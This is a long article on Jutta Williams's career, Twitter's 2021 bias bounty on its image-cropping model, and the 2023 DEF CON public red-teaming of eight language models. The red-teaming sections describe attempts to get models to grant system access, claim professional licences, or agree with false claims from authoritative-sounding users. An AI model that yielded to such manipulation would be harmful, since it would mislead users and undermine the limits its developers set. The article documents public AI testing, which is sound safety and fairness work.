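# Jutta Williams and the founding of Humane Intelligence

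## Work in security and privacy before Twitter

Jutta Williams is a security and privacy specialist who co-founded Humane Intelligence with the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury. The nonprofit has members of the public test AI systems for bias and other harms. Williams was its chief operating officer in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jutta Williams* (2023), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference on AI.

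### Four terms

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in software. Someone might notice that changing one digit in a web address opens another customer's account, report it to the company and collect a fee. In a 2023 interview on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, *BigTech Privacy; Responsible AI; and Bias Bounties at DEF CON*, Williams said that a company's own security team is small and cannot look everywhere. A bounty, she explained, adds a large outside workforce and gives people who find a flaw a reason to tell the company rather than sell the information on the dark web.

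A bias bounty is a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding bias or other harms in an algorithm, model or dataset. An entrant might win a prize for showing that a photo-cropping tool tends to cut people in wheelchairs out of the frame. Williams argued that people who find such problems have nowhere to report them, because bug bounties do not take reports of gender bias and no help centre has a ticket category for it. She also admitted that the analogy with security is rough. Paying for errors means somebody has to verify each one, and people still disagree about what counts as bias.

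Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. At a 2023 event that Williams helped design, one participant tried to get a language model to add him to a list of people with access to a restricted system, and even a refusal could give him a clue for his next attempt.

Privacy engineering is the work of turning privacy law and policy into technical requirements and building them into products. For example, if a law lets users demand that a company delete their data, a privacy engineer has to find every database that holds the data and write scripts that erase it reliably. Williams described the steps as reading the regulation and the enforcement cases, turning them into a business requirement and then a technical one, and only then building. Few people enter the field knowing both law and engineering, and in her view most learn the one they lack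 on the job.

### Defence cryptography and healthcare

Williams's first degree was in political science, from the University of Utah, according to *Ms. Jutta Williams*, an undated profile from ISSIP, a professional society for service innovation. She said on the podcast that she had not planned a career in technology. She took an administrative job with the US government in Turkey, got a security clearance, and returned to the United States to work on a help desk. She then became a systems administrator, a network operations manager and eventually a researcher on cryptographic systems for the Department of Defense.

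Around 2002 and 2003, that research included public key infrastructure. Each user has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user or check the user's signature. A trusted authority issues certificates that tie each public key to a named person or machine, so that people know whose key it is. Williams recalled sitting in on a privacy board's discussion of the possible long-term effects of technology that keeps information secret, and deciding there that privacy was her calling.

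Williams then earned a master's degree in information security policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University, where her adviser was Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy. The biographies don't include the year. She continued to work in security engineering because, she said, those were the jobs that existed, but she was more interested in whether an organisation used data appropriately than in how to keep attackers out. An organisation can secure its data against outsiders and still use it in objectionable ways, and much of her later work is about that problem.

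Williams's healthcare years are the best documented part of her career before Twitter. According to InformationWeek's *Jutta Williams*, she spent nearly ten years with federal bodies, then worked as a compliance consultant at Deloitte and Touche, then became director of corporate compliance and chief privacy officer at Intermountain Healthcare, a nonprofit hospital system in Utah. She joined a second system, Health First, on September 15, 2014 as its first corporate information assurance officer, and became interim chief compliance officer that December. Later biographies describe her as "Chief Privacy, Security and Compliance Officer" for two healthcare companies, which suggests she held all three titles at both. The dated sources indicate that she was chief privacy officer at Intermountain and held the information assurance and interim chief compliance roles at Health First.

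One document from the period shows what the work was like. In May 2011 federal regulators had proposed giving patients a right to a report on everyone who had opened their electronic records. Williams (2013), in *Written Testimony for Virtual Hearing on Accounting of Disclosures*, set out Intermountain's case against the idea:

- A report on one patient, for one month, from one computer system ran to nearly 900 pages, and patients who saw it found it useless.
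- The logs could show who had opened a record but never why.
- Over 90% of patients who asked for an investigation already suspected a particular person. In 12 years only one had asked for a list of every employee who had looked.
- Upgrading all the affected systems would cost upwards of $100 million.

Intermountain preferred to investigate complaints by hand. Its privacy staff compared the access logs with time cards, appointment histories and home addresses, which could show whether the employee was a neighbour of the patient. If the access still looked odd, they interviewed the employee. The testimony also included a request that regulators let older systems use a reasonable substitute for full logging.

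The company was arguing against a rule that would have cost it a lot of money, and the figures are its own. Williams's signature on the covering letter doesn't establish how much of the text she drafted. Preparing it was still privacy engineering in the sense above, because somebody had to take a proposed legal right, work out what the machines would need to record, and notice that the result would not tell patients what they wanted to know.

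### Google, Facebook and the AI standards committee

Google recruited Williams in 2015, according to *Jutta Williams*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The year may be unreliable, because the same profile gives December 2020 as her start date at a later employer, Bolt, which does not fit with her running a contest at Twitter in 2021.

Her first job at Google was data protection for the medical AI research team, which the company later launched publicly as Google Health. GRC World Forums' *Jutta Williams* lists her as regulatory lead for "Medical Brain", apparently the team's internal name. She also founded an engineering compliance consulting team that served all the companies of Alphabet, Google's parent. At Facebook she was a technical lead in the central privacy team and ran one of its four work streams for privacy remediation, the repair of existing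 products and practices to meet privacy requirements. These details come from short biographies of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves. They are adequate evidence that she held these posts, but they do not name a product that changed because of her work or date the Facebook job.

Williams chaired the US Technical Advisory Group, the national body of experts behind the American delegation, as the ISSIP profile correctly states. Several biographies instead call her the "inaugural Chairperson" and head of the US delegation to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, for AI standards. Readers could easily take that to mean that she chaired SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The chair of SC 42 was Wael William Diab, appointed by its parent body, JTC 1, in the resolution that created the committee.

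The dates of the chairmanship are approximate. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was still inviting Americans to join the advisory group that January, before SC 42's first meeting in April. A 2019 AcademyHealth conference biography describes Williams as the current US chair. The ISSIP profile, written when she was at Facebook, describes her as a former chair who still served as a technical expert. INCITS, which runs the US group, lists officers from 2024 but none earlier on its *AI* page, so the evidence that she held the post comes from the biographies.

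*Artificial Intelligence* (Diab, 2019), an official slide deck from January 2019, listed Williams as the committee's editor for TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI systems that was then an editor's draft. Her editorship was short, as the deck's March update showed that the committee had begun looking for a new editor in February (Diab, 2019). The finished report was not published until November 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), so Williams should not be credited with the final text. The slides do show that she was working on algorithmic bias more than two years before the Twitter contest.

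### Personal data in three workplaces

On the podcast, Williams compared how her employers had thought about personal data. In healthcare, she said, everyone saw themselves as an extension of the doctor's promise of confidentiality, so a privacy officer did not have to fight the culture. She was shocked that people at Google treated data as fuel for large-scale technology rather than as something that came from and belonged to a person. This changed while she was there, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation arrived and the public grew more worried about privacy. According to Williams, Facebook respected data for the growth and margins it delivered, and any privacy change that hurt either was "a really uphill slog".

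This is one person's account, given from memory while she worked for another social media company, Reddit. She also held these jobs in different years, while attitudes across the industry were changing. At least one detail is wrong. The transcript gives her first healthcare employer 130,000 employees, about as many as Google, but her own 2013 testimony puts Intermountain at about 34,000. The testimony also gives a slightly less favorable picture of healthcare. Intermountain's privacy office spent much of its effort on patients who suspected a particular employee of snooping, and the company weighed the cost of transparency much as any company would.

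### AI governance as an extension of data governance

Williams's main view about AI at this point was that companies should govern it through the structures they already have for data. She described machine learning as "basically big data with statistics on top", while acknowledging that this was an oversimplification. If that is roughly right, deciding whether to deploy a model resembles deciding whether to use a large dataset to solve a problem, which privacy teams already do. They are used to weighing such trade-offs, but would have to learn some new things, such as what makes a sample representative and how a training set and a feedback loop work. Review boards are also expensive to set up, so a company is more likely to keep one going if it reuses a forum it already has.

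A model can do harm even when nobody has misused personal data. A system for spotting skin cancer might be trained on securely stored photographs from patients who all gave informed consent. If most of those patients had pale skin, the system may miss tumours on dark skin. It could still pass a standard privacy review, which covers consent, purpose, access and retention. Privacy rules may even make the problem harder to detect, since testing for unequal performance requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, and privacy teams usually prefer to hold less of this information.

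The standards work supports the objection. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others, and the definition does not mention personal data. The scope ISO/IEC set for the bias report runs from data collection through design and testing to use, so a team that looked only at the data would miss most of it.

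Williams did not answer this objection directly, but much of what she said elsewhere in the interview addresses it. She wanted checks at every stage of development, covering the design, the training data and the model's error rates. She wanted these checks to continue after launch, because a model that keeps learning can drift from its original performance. She asked whether the people behind the training data resembled the people who would use the product. She pointed out that bias can be something other than social, such as a model getting its arithmetic wrong. She also thought anyone affected by an algorithm should be able to report a problem with it, even if it had not used their data.

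I think this rescues the view, but at a price.

 

Most privacy offices do not test a model's outputs on different groups of people. Once data governance includes that testing, the claim becomes an organisational one, that the existing privacy forum is a sensible place to house AI review. This is plausible, particularly for a company that would otherwise have no review. Her assurance that the new skills are not much of a stretch is less convincing, because measuring whether a classifier fails one group more often than another is statistical work, and experience with consent and retention rules is limited preparation for it.

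### Education before technical controls

Williams also argued that a compliance programme should start with education, training, policies and standards before moving on to technical controls. She said privacy engineers focus on the controls and neglect the rest because it "is just not sexy". She called the neglected tasks force-multiplying because an engineer who understands the rules can apply them to every product they work on, including those the privacy team never reviews. To support this, she cited the seven elements of a compliance programme, a framework familiar from healthcare, and said the first four concern knowledge.

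Williams wanted controls as well as education. At the time of the interview, she was trying to hire more technical people at Reddit to build automated deletion and other controls that work the same way every time. Intermountain's experience fits her placing education before controls fairly well, since its logs were of little use without trained staff who could work out why someone had opened a record.

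Education helps most when people would do the right thing if they knew what it was, and her description of Facebook fits that less well. If privacy changes stalled there because they threatened growth, the obstacle was what the company rewarded, and a better-trained engineer would have faced it too.

Williams applied the same reasoning to the public testing of AI. She said of the 2023 event, "we're just trying to get knowledge out there", and acknowledged that it might not yet be the right knowledge.

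## Twitter's META team and the 2021 bias bounty

Williams joined Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta) two or three months before Chowdhury arrived to direct it. Chowdhury came to Twitter when it bought her AI risk management start-up, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Williams's job as product lead was to turn the team's research into things the company would ship. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, she described Chowdhury as the source of thought leadership and her own role as "go big, go fast". She also said she recruited a large group of data scientists.

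In April 2021 the two announced Responsible Machine Learning, a company-wide initiative led by META. Twitter assigned the team to look for unintended harms in the company's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first. The working group included staff from research, product, and trust and safety. The company promised to publish its findings, including some unsuccessful attempts at fixes, and said the work might lead it to remove an algorithm.

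That October, the META team reported that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. Williams told Platformer that the weighting of recommendations might be part of the cause, but that nobody yet knew. She thought ranking algorithms were worth saving if people could control what went into them, for instance by setting how much profanity they would tolerate.

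### How Twitter cropped photos

The team's best-known work concerned a saliency model, a model that predicts which point of an image people will look at first. Twitter began using one in 2018 to fit photos of every shape into a tidy timeline. It trained the model on public datasets recording where people's eyes went when they looked at pictures. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, set out the procedure:

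1. The model divides the image into a grid and predicts a saliency score for each point.
2. A cropping routine takes the highest-scoring point and the shape of preview that the device needs.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves nearly mirror each other, the routine crops around the centre.
4. Otherwise it trims either the height or the width, and tries to keep the highest-scoring point inside the frame.

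If a tall photo shows one person at the top and another at the bottom, a wide preview has room for only one of them. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that Twitter's crop favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of users then ran their own tests. Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that it had tested the model for bias before launch, and called its failure to publish the method an oversight.

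### The audit

 

Kyra Yee and Tao Tantipongpipat of META carried out the new audit with Shubhanshu Mishra of Twitter's Content Understanding Research team, which worked on models for the types of content in tweets. Williams and Chowdhury are not among the authors. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, they joined META while the research was under way.

The researchers collected 4,073 labelled photos of celebrities from Wikidata and compared four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined the photos side by side, ran the model and noted which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups.

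Their yardstick was demographic parity, under which each group should win about half the time. Formally, the model disfavours group *a* against group *b* if

P(focal point on the person from *a*) / P(focal point on the person from *b*) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the slack allowed. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the gaps as distances from 50%:

| Comparison | Favoured group | Gap from 50% |
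|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 points |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 points |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 points |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 points |

A four-point gap from parity means white people won about 54% of the time and Black people 46%, a ratio of roughly 0.85. The widest gap was between white women and Black men, where the women won 63.5% of the time. The margin of error was about one point, so chance doesn't explain these results.

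The cause is less certain. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the peak scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. So the race gap depended partly on what surrounded the face. Yee and colleagues suggested that contrast might explain this, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. They called this explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the result.

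The researchers also found a problem with always choosing the highest score, which they named argmax bias. Several faces in a group photo may score almost the same, yet the model picks the same face every time. Everyone who uploads that photo gets the same crop, and if the photo is widely shared, more people see that crop.

The paper recommended dropping saliency-based cropping and letting users choose how they appeared, since even a model that treated every group equally would take that choice away from them. Twitter had begun testing uncropped photos on phones in March 2021 and released the change to everyone by May.

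### Did the model crop women "from neck to navel"?

Williams said on the podcast that the model had learned to crop women "from neck to navel for the most part". She blamed the training data, much of which, she said, came from computer science students on college campuses.

Her team's paper contradicts this. Yee and colleagues selected 100 photos of each gender, choosing tall pictures with more than one salient region because these were more likely to produce a crop away from the face. At most three photos of each gender produced such a crop. In those cases, the crop usually centered on a number on a sports jersey or a badge. Ten more photos of each gender, chosen for exposed skin, gave similar results. The samples were small and the authors called the analysis preliminary, but a model that cropped most women this way would be very unlikely to produce so few cases.

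In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested 336 full-length photos of women standing in front of walls of logos at red-carpet events. Twitter's model produced crops resembling a male gaze in 138 of them (41%), and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% across the albums with published rates. Google's and Apple's croppers almost always kept the crop on the face.

Even in these cases, the model often selected a logo or an accessory rather than the body. A wide crop of a tall photo keeps only a narrow band, so a crop centered on a logo at waist height cuts off the head. The crops were degrading to the women in those photos whatever the cause, and users had good reason to complain. But Williams's "for the most part" is wrong about the model in general.

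Her broader complaint about eye-tracking data is better supported. She told Tech Brew that models trained on it multiply an unconscious bias because nobody sets out to make them fair. Twitter also concluded in its review of the contest, quoted in Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues*, that the biases often came from the training data.

### Who had the idea

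J.B. Rubinovitz proposed bias bounties in 2018, so the idea did not begin at Twitter. Accounts differ on how it reached the company, and Williams gave two of them.

In *Twitter announces first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, a ZDNet report from the time of the launch, Williams said that Chowdhury raised the idea with her and the chief technology officer. Chowdhury had just spoken with the organisers of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that holds events at the DEF CON hacker conference. Two years later, on the podcast, Williams said that people from AI Village had suggested a bias bounty and that "we" had wondered what one was.

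Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the idea came to her at DEF CON three years before the contest, and that Twitter was the first large company where she thought the leadership might agree to it. Humane Intelligence's history page also credits Chowdhury.

Williams's 2021 account deserves more weight because she gave it within weeks of the events and it fits what Chowdhury said. AI Village probably prompted the bounty by emailing Chowdhury to invite proposals. The evidence suggests that Rubinovitz had published the concept earlier, Chowdhury brought it to Twitter, and Williams helped make it happen. Williams did not claim sole credit in either account.

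### Four weeks of preparation

According to Tech Brew, the team was looking at the invitation on June 16, 2021, and had to answer AI Village by July 16. DEF CON was in the first week of August. Chowdhury got approval from Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, and she and Williams then met with the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, between his other meetings. Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, a user researcher who had joined a few weeks earlier, did much of the work with them.

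Several colleagues credited Williams with getting the contest through the company. Yee said that she made "administrative walls disappear". These were the main ones:

- The legal terms had to let anyone in the world take part.
- HackerOne, the bug bounty platform hosting the contest, needed a workable contract.
- Marketing had to keep the contest distinct from Twitter's security bounty, which would reject reports of bias.
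- The team needed a budget.
- Some staff worried about giving away trade secrets.

The last worry was fairly easy to answer because Twitter had already published the cropping code. With other bottlenecks, Williams said, it helped to remind people that Agrawal was supportive. This account is stronger evidence of what she did than the short biographies of her earlier career, because it comes from people who worked with her and describes particular tasks.

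Inquirer's *Twitter to offer 'bounty' to find algorithmic bias* (2021) attributed the public announcement to Chowdhury and Williams. Twitter accepted entries from July 30 until just before midnight, Pacific time, on August 6 (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could download the model and submit an assessment of the harms it might cause.

Four judges chose the winners: Ariel Herbert-Voss, an OpenAI researcher and co-founder of AI Village; Matt Mitchell, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation; Patrick Hall, a scientist at the AI law firm Bnh.ai; and Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, Twitter's head of security. Eight entries had arrived when Williams went to bed on the final night, and there were about four times as many when she woke. The team had less than 48 hours to read and grade the entries before passing them to the judges. Williams helped enter everything in a spreadsheet.

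### The scoring rubric

People disagree about what counts as harm, which makes it harder to judge than a security flaw that either lets an attacker in or doesn't. Chowdhury said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* that the rubric was the hardest part. Researchers had written plenty of taxonomies of harm, but she found little that broke them into separate items and put a value on each.

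Twitter's rubric gave base points for the type of harm and adjusted them for its severity, the number of users affected, and the quality of the evidence. It covered unintentional harms, which an ordinary photo might trigger, and intentional ones, which someone could cause with a specially designed image. Two entrants published their own scoring, which preserves some of the point values.

Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the model on photos of homes and possessions from families with different incomes. It tended to favour cheap rooms, perhaps because they were cluttered, and expensive objects, which were often shinier or carried logos. Verő scored the entry like this:

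- **Base points:** stereotyping 20, erasure 15, under-representation 20 and reputational harm 8, making 63.
- **Multipliers:** damage 1.2, affected users 1.3, likelihood 1.3, justification 1.0 and clarity 1.5, making 6.3.
- **Total:** 63 × 6.3 = 396.9, before any extra credit for creativity.

Verő assigned these scores, not the judges. A second entrant, mattjdavis, also added the multipliers in *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm* and got 6.2. That entry scored 93 as erasure, worth 15 base points, or 124 as "ex-nomination", which means treating a dominant group as the human norm. The score of 124 implies 20 base points, although the written formula has 15.

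The two entries differ widely mostly because the entrants counted harms differently. Verő added four categories together, while mattjdavis treated two as alternatives. Adding those two would have given mattjdavis 35 base points and a score of 217. If the judges accepted Verő's reading, an entrant could gain far more by naming another kind of harm than by improving the evidence for the first.

### What the winners found

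Twitter awarded $7,000 in five prizes. Reports differ on the amount of the second prize, but Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) lists it as $1,000, which fits the total.

| Award | Entrant | Prize | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bogdan Kulynych | $3,500 | The model favoured slim, young, feminine faces with light or warm skin |
| Second | HALT AI | $1,000 | It tended to pass over people with white or grey hair and could crop out wheelchair users |
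| Third | Roya Pakzad | $500 | It preferred Latin script to Arabic in memes |
| Most innovative | Vincenzo di Cicco | $1,000 | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Anonymous | $1,000 | Small additions to an image could manipulate the crop |

Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, used an image generator to make 16 realistic faces. *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022) describes how Kulynych then altered each face so that Twitter's model found it more salient, and looked at what had changed. This has an advantage over comparing photos of different people, which also differ in lighting, pose and background. But the generator may change several features at once, so the method cannot always show which change made the face more salient.

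The entry from mattjdavis gives Pakzad's result some independent support. The entrant paired words in 12 languages and found a strong preference for Latin scripts. Longer words might have explained this, so the entrant repeated the test with nonsense words of matching width, and the preference remained. But Tamil also did well, so the preference was not simply for Latin script over all others.

The judges disagreed, and some META staff were attached to entries that were not going to win, so the team created honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low under the rubric.

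### Objections to the contest

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the rubric but objected to awarding extra points based on the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock, its research director, told Tech Brew that small groups often suffer the worst harms, and that the rule would discourage work on bias against trans people.

The objection is sound, but judging by the published scores, the effect seems to have been modest. Lowering Verő's mark for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would cut the total by about 5%. Harm to a small group usually occurs less often, so the mark for likelihood might fall too, which would bring the cut to about 10%. That could still decide a close contest, and entrants who read the rules may have chosen larger groups from the start.

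The short deadline was another weakness. Verő had time to test only 31 of 1,046 photo categories. Kulynych said in The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) that there had not been enough time for rigour and that his own entry had many limitations. But he thought speed was also a strength, because a company could act on an early warning rather than leave harmful software in place for years while researchers gathered proof. This is a good defence if somebody follows up the warnings with fuller tests.

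Kulynych had a deeper worry about the comparison with software bugs. An algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people on a site may be doing what its owner wants. A bounty is much less useful when the harm comes from the business goal than when it comes from a fault the company would be glad to learn about.

Twitter was also already withdrawing the model, so the contest cannot have caused the original decision. It had shown standard photos uncropped on phones since May, although its website still used the algorithm. Twitter told ZDNet that the contest's aim "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". It wanted to reward outside researchers and learn about possible harms, and it noted that other companies used the same public eye-tracking data.

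That is a reasonable purpose for a first trial. It also made the trial easier, because nobody had to defend a product Twitter intended to keep. In a 2022 report, the Algorithmic Justice League argued that companies need people and procedures to assess reports of harm and act on them. The contest hardly tested Twitter's ability to do this.

The report also warned against favouring technical skill over the knowledge of affected communities. Williams had hoped to hear what harm meant to a much broader group than the usual specialists. Anyone could enter, but a competitive submission generally required running the model's code and analysing the results. When ZDNet asked whether Twitter would hold another contest, the company said it hoped such programmes would become more community-driven.

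## How the bounty and red-teaming formats developed after Twitter

Twitter did not run a second contest. Williams, who left the company before Chowdhury did, said on The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that the two had wanted the idea to continue. In 2022 they and a few other volunteers launched Bias Buccaneers, a pirate-themed group that set out to run regular bias bounties. According to Orange, the founders also included Ben Colman, chief executive of a deepfake-detection start-up, and Subho Majumdar, who managed AI projects at a large technology company.

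### The Bias Buccaneers contest

The group opened its only known contest on October 20, 2022, at CAMLIS, a conference on AI security. In the OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties* (2023), the group wrote that the contest would last one month. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) gives its length as about six weeks, which would explain why Orange dates the contest to December.

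At Twitter, entrants had looked for harms in a finished model. Bias Buccaneers had them build a model instead. They received 15,000 computer-generated pictures of faces and had to label each one with its likely skin tone, perceived gender and age group. Only some of the training pictures came with labels, so entrants could learn from those, look for patterns in the unlabelled ones, or combine the two. The organisers scored four things:

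- how accurately the model labelled each of the three attributes
- how far its accuracy differed between classes, such as lighter and darker skin
- how random its labels were on noisy images
- how efficiently the code ran

Measuring differences between classes made this a contest about bias. Suppose model A labels skin tone correctly for 95% of light faces and 75% of dark ones, while model B manages 84% and 82%. With equal numbers of light and dark faces, A is more accurate overall (85% against 83%), but its gap between the two groups is 20 points, compared with two for B.

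A labelling model could help auditors, since most photo collections don't come with labels. Twitter's researchers could compare how the cropper treated different groups only because their celebrity photos were already labelled. Still, the contest stretched the term "bias bounty", because entrants were building a tool that might help find bias rather than reporting bias in a system people used.

The prizes totalled $16,000: $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000 for the top three, and $4,000 for the best model trained without labels. Williams remembered plenty of participation and "some great prizes". Kucenko and colleagues, who searched in November 2024, found no announcement of winners or results, and the group's website was down. Entrants kept the rights to their work and could keep their code private. So there is no public evidence of how good the models were or whether the fairness measure changed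 who won. The group had planned to write follow-up briefs for companies and governments. It had also warned that one successful bounty is very different from a lasting programme, which has to put its lessons into practice.

### The Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge

Williams said that she and Chowdhury created Humane Intelligence to hold the next event, which was much larger. In August 2023 Humane Intelligence, AI Village and the nonprofit SeedAI invited people at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference to attack eight large language models. Williams co-designed the challenge. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (2023), the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

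Williams said planning began in June. The team was still programming the day before the doors opened, and it ran out of network cables. About 2,500 people were queuing before the start, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

Each participant had 50 minutes at a computer and a list of 21 tasks. Participants who thought a model had broken its guardrails, the limits its developer had set, submitted the conversation. The organisers checked it and gave points if they agreed. People could queue again for another session, and the winner took part several times. The models were disguised under the names of chemical elements, such as Iron and Cobalt, but some would reveal what they were if asked, and Williams admitted that she had encouraged people to ask.

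The topics included cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights. One task was to get a model to claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's licence. Another was to get it to invent false history from an encyclopedia article. The organisers matched tasks to principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House policy document. The therapist task came under "Notice and Explanation", since someone who mistakes a chatbot for a therapist has not had proper notice of what they are dealing with.

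### What the organisers learned from 17,000 conversations

According to the organisers' transparency report, 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations over two and a half days. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary. Participants averaged seven or eight conversations each, with about ten messages per conversation based on the press release's total of 165,000. In the podcast transcript, Williams gives a total of 300 participants, which must be a mistake, because she also says they aimed for 3,000 and didn't quite reach it.

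The report has three main findings. The most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompt-writing, so a filter that blocked them might also block legitimate requests. A user who sounded authoritative could get a model to agree with something false. When users supplied aggressive content, the models mostly matched its tone without making it more extreme, and in a few cases made it less aggressive.

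Because sounding authoritative had worked, the authors also concluded that users may push a model towards the answer they want without meaning to. People are more conversational with chatbots than with search engines, and they mention their preferences and personal details. The conclusion is plausible, but the people at DEF CON were trying to make the models fail. Showing that it happens by accident would take a study of ordinary conversations.

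The data cannot show which company's model was safest, because the conversations were not labeled with the makers' names and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection around it. Williams's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that the models that were hardest to break were also less useful.

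The report's five authors were Victor Storchan, Ravin Kumar, Chowdhury, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and Sven Cattell. They included people from Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, and all the design partners, including companies, received the report for review before publication. The authors said they did the analysis independently, which may well be true, but the report was not an arm's-length audit. Williams is not an author, so the evidence for her contribution concerns the design and running of the event.

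She wanted the event to teach people how easily these models produce misinformation and to build a database of how people attack them. The teaching seems to have gone well. She recalled a serious red teamer sitting next to a grandmother, both absorbed, and the organisers had sponsored about 212 community college students to attend. The event was more limited as a safety check. It covered only text, and Humane Intelligence's own researchers wrote in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) that public red teaming could not replace other measures.

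### The three formats compared

| | Twitter, 2021 | Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | DEF CON 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | One image-cropping model | Models that entrants built to label faces | Eight language models |
| Who could enter | Anyone with a HackerOne account | No known restrictions | People at the conference, including sponsored students |
| Time allowed | One week | About six weeks | 50 minutes a session, with repeats |
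| Scoring | Points for the type of harm, adjusted for severity, reach and evidence | Accuracy, gaps between classes, noisy images, efficiency | Points for completed tasks |
| Checking | Staff, then four judges | Comparison with known labels | Organisers reviewed submissions |
| Reward | $7,000 in five prizes | $16,000 in four prizes | Graphics cards from Nvidia |

Security practice is the best documented influence on these formats. According to the Bias Buccaneers account, the idea of open entry and rewards for outsiders came from bug bounties, and the Twitter contest was the group's starting point. Twitter had also named the security field as its inspiration. The 2023 scoring came from security too. Williams described the event as a Jeopardy-style "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which players pick problems from a board and earn points for solving them. But she thought the checking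 of submissions made it closer to structured public feedback, Humane Intelligence's name for collecting and checking the public's findings through set tasks.

The 2023 tasks drew on the White House blueprint, and Nvidia, a partner in the event, provided the prizes. Williams linked the time limit to making the challenge accessible to everyone. No source explains why the 2022 contest had entrants build a model, or why it scored them against known labels. Its longer deadline would have suited the Twitter entrants who complained of having only a week, but no source gives that as the reason or traces the checking in 2022 or 2023 to what happened at Twitter.

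### Paying for reports and refusing them

Williams called paying people to find errors in algorithms "super problematic". She pointed to the work of verifying reports and the unsettled question of how much bias comes from the model and how much from the society that produced the data.

The DEF CON format avoids much of this difficulty. The organisers define in advance what counts as a failure in each task, and extra points cost them nothing. But participants can only confirm problems the organisers have already thought of. Twitter's contest was meant to find harms that its own staff had missed, and an entry about grey hair or Arabic script would not have fitted a fixed list unless someone had already included that problem.

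AI Village also objected that once the organisers of a competition have awarded the prizes, they owe the losers no explanation. In a real bounty programme, rejecting a report has consequences. The bounty platform Bugcrowd can pay a researcher from its own fund if a company wrongly rejects their report, and if this happens too often, it may remove the company. If a company runs its own programme and decides that a report is not a vulnerability, the finder can publish it immediately. AI Village classed both Twitter's 2021 contest and a bias bounty that the US Department of Defense ran in 2024 as competitions.

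The criticism is fair, because Twitter did not publish the winners' scores and a losing entrant could not see how the judges had applied the rubric. It applies even more to the 2022 contest, which left no public results. It matters less where the organisers only want to teach people or try out a method. AI Village accepted that competitions prepare the people involved, even if they do not prepare the systems for handling reports. It also thought Google and Microsoft were sensible to leave bias out of their AI bounties, because proving that a model behaves badly takes so much care.

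At its next DEF CON event, in August 2024, AI Village tried to run a real bounty. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of OLMo's safety programme sat on a panel and paid for reports showing that the model's documentation should tell the public more about its purpose, abilities or hazards. Deciding whether the documentation should change was more manageable than settling what bias is. But the panel was judging reports about its own side's product, so the right to challenge a rejection would still matter. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the one before.

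### Bounties for different levels of skill

For DEF CON in 2024, Williams had hoped to put the challenge online so that more people could enter, allow teams, and offer separate paths for learners and competitors. She also wanted better lighting and music, because the 2023 room had felt like a corporate boardroom.

Humane Intelligence's own bounties came closer to this. They began in May 2024, online, with entry open to individuals and teams around the world. The first set used the DEF CON data and covered three kinds of failure: factuality, bias and misdirection. Each had three levels:

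- Beginners looked for gaps in a dataset, proposed new categories to fill them, and wrote five prompts for each category. The prize was $800.
- Intermediate entrants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, for $1,000.
- Advanced entrants built a model to predict how likely a prompt was to produce a bad answer, for $1,500.

The programme resembles what Williams wished for, but no source says her wishes shaped it. She was talking about the DEF CON event, and the Twitter and Bias Buccaneers contests had both already accepted entries online.

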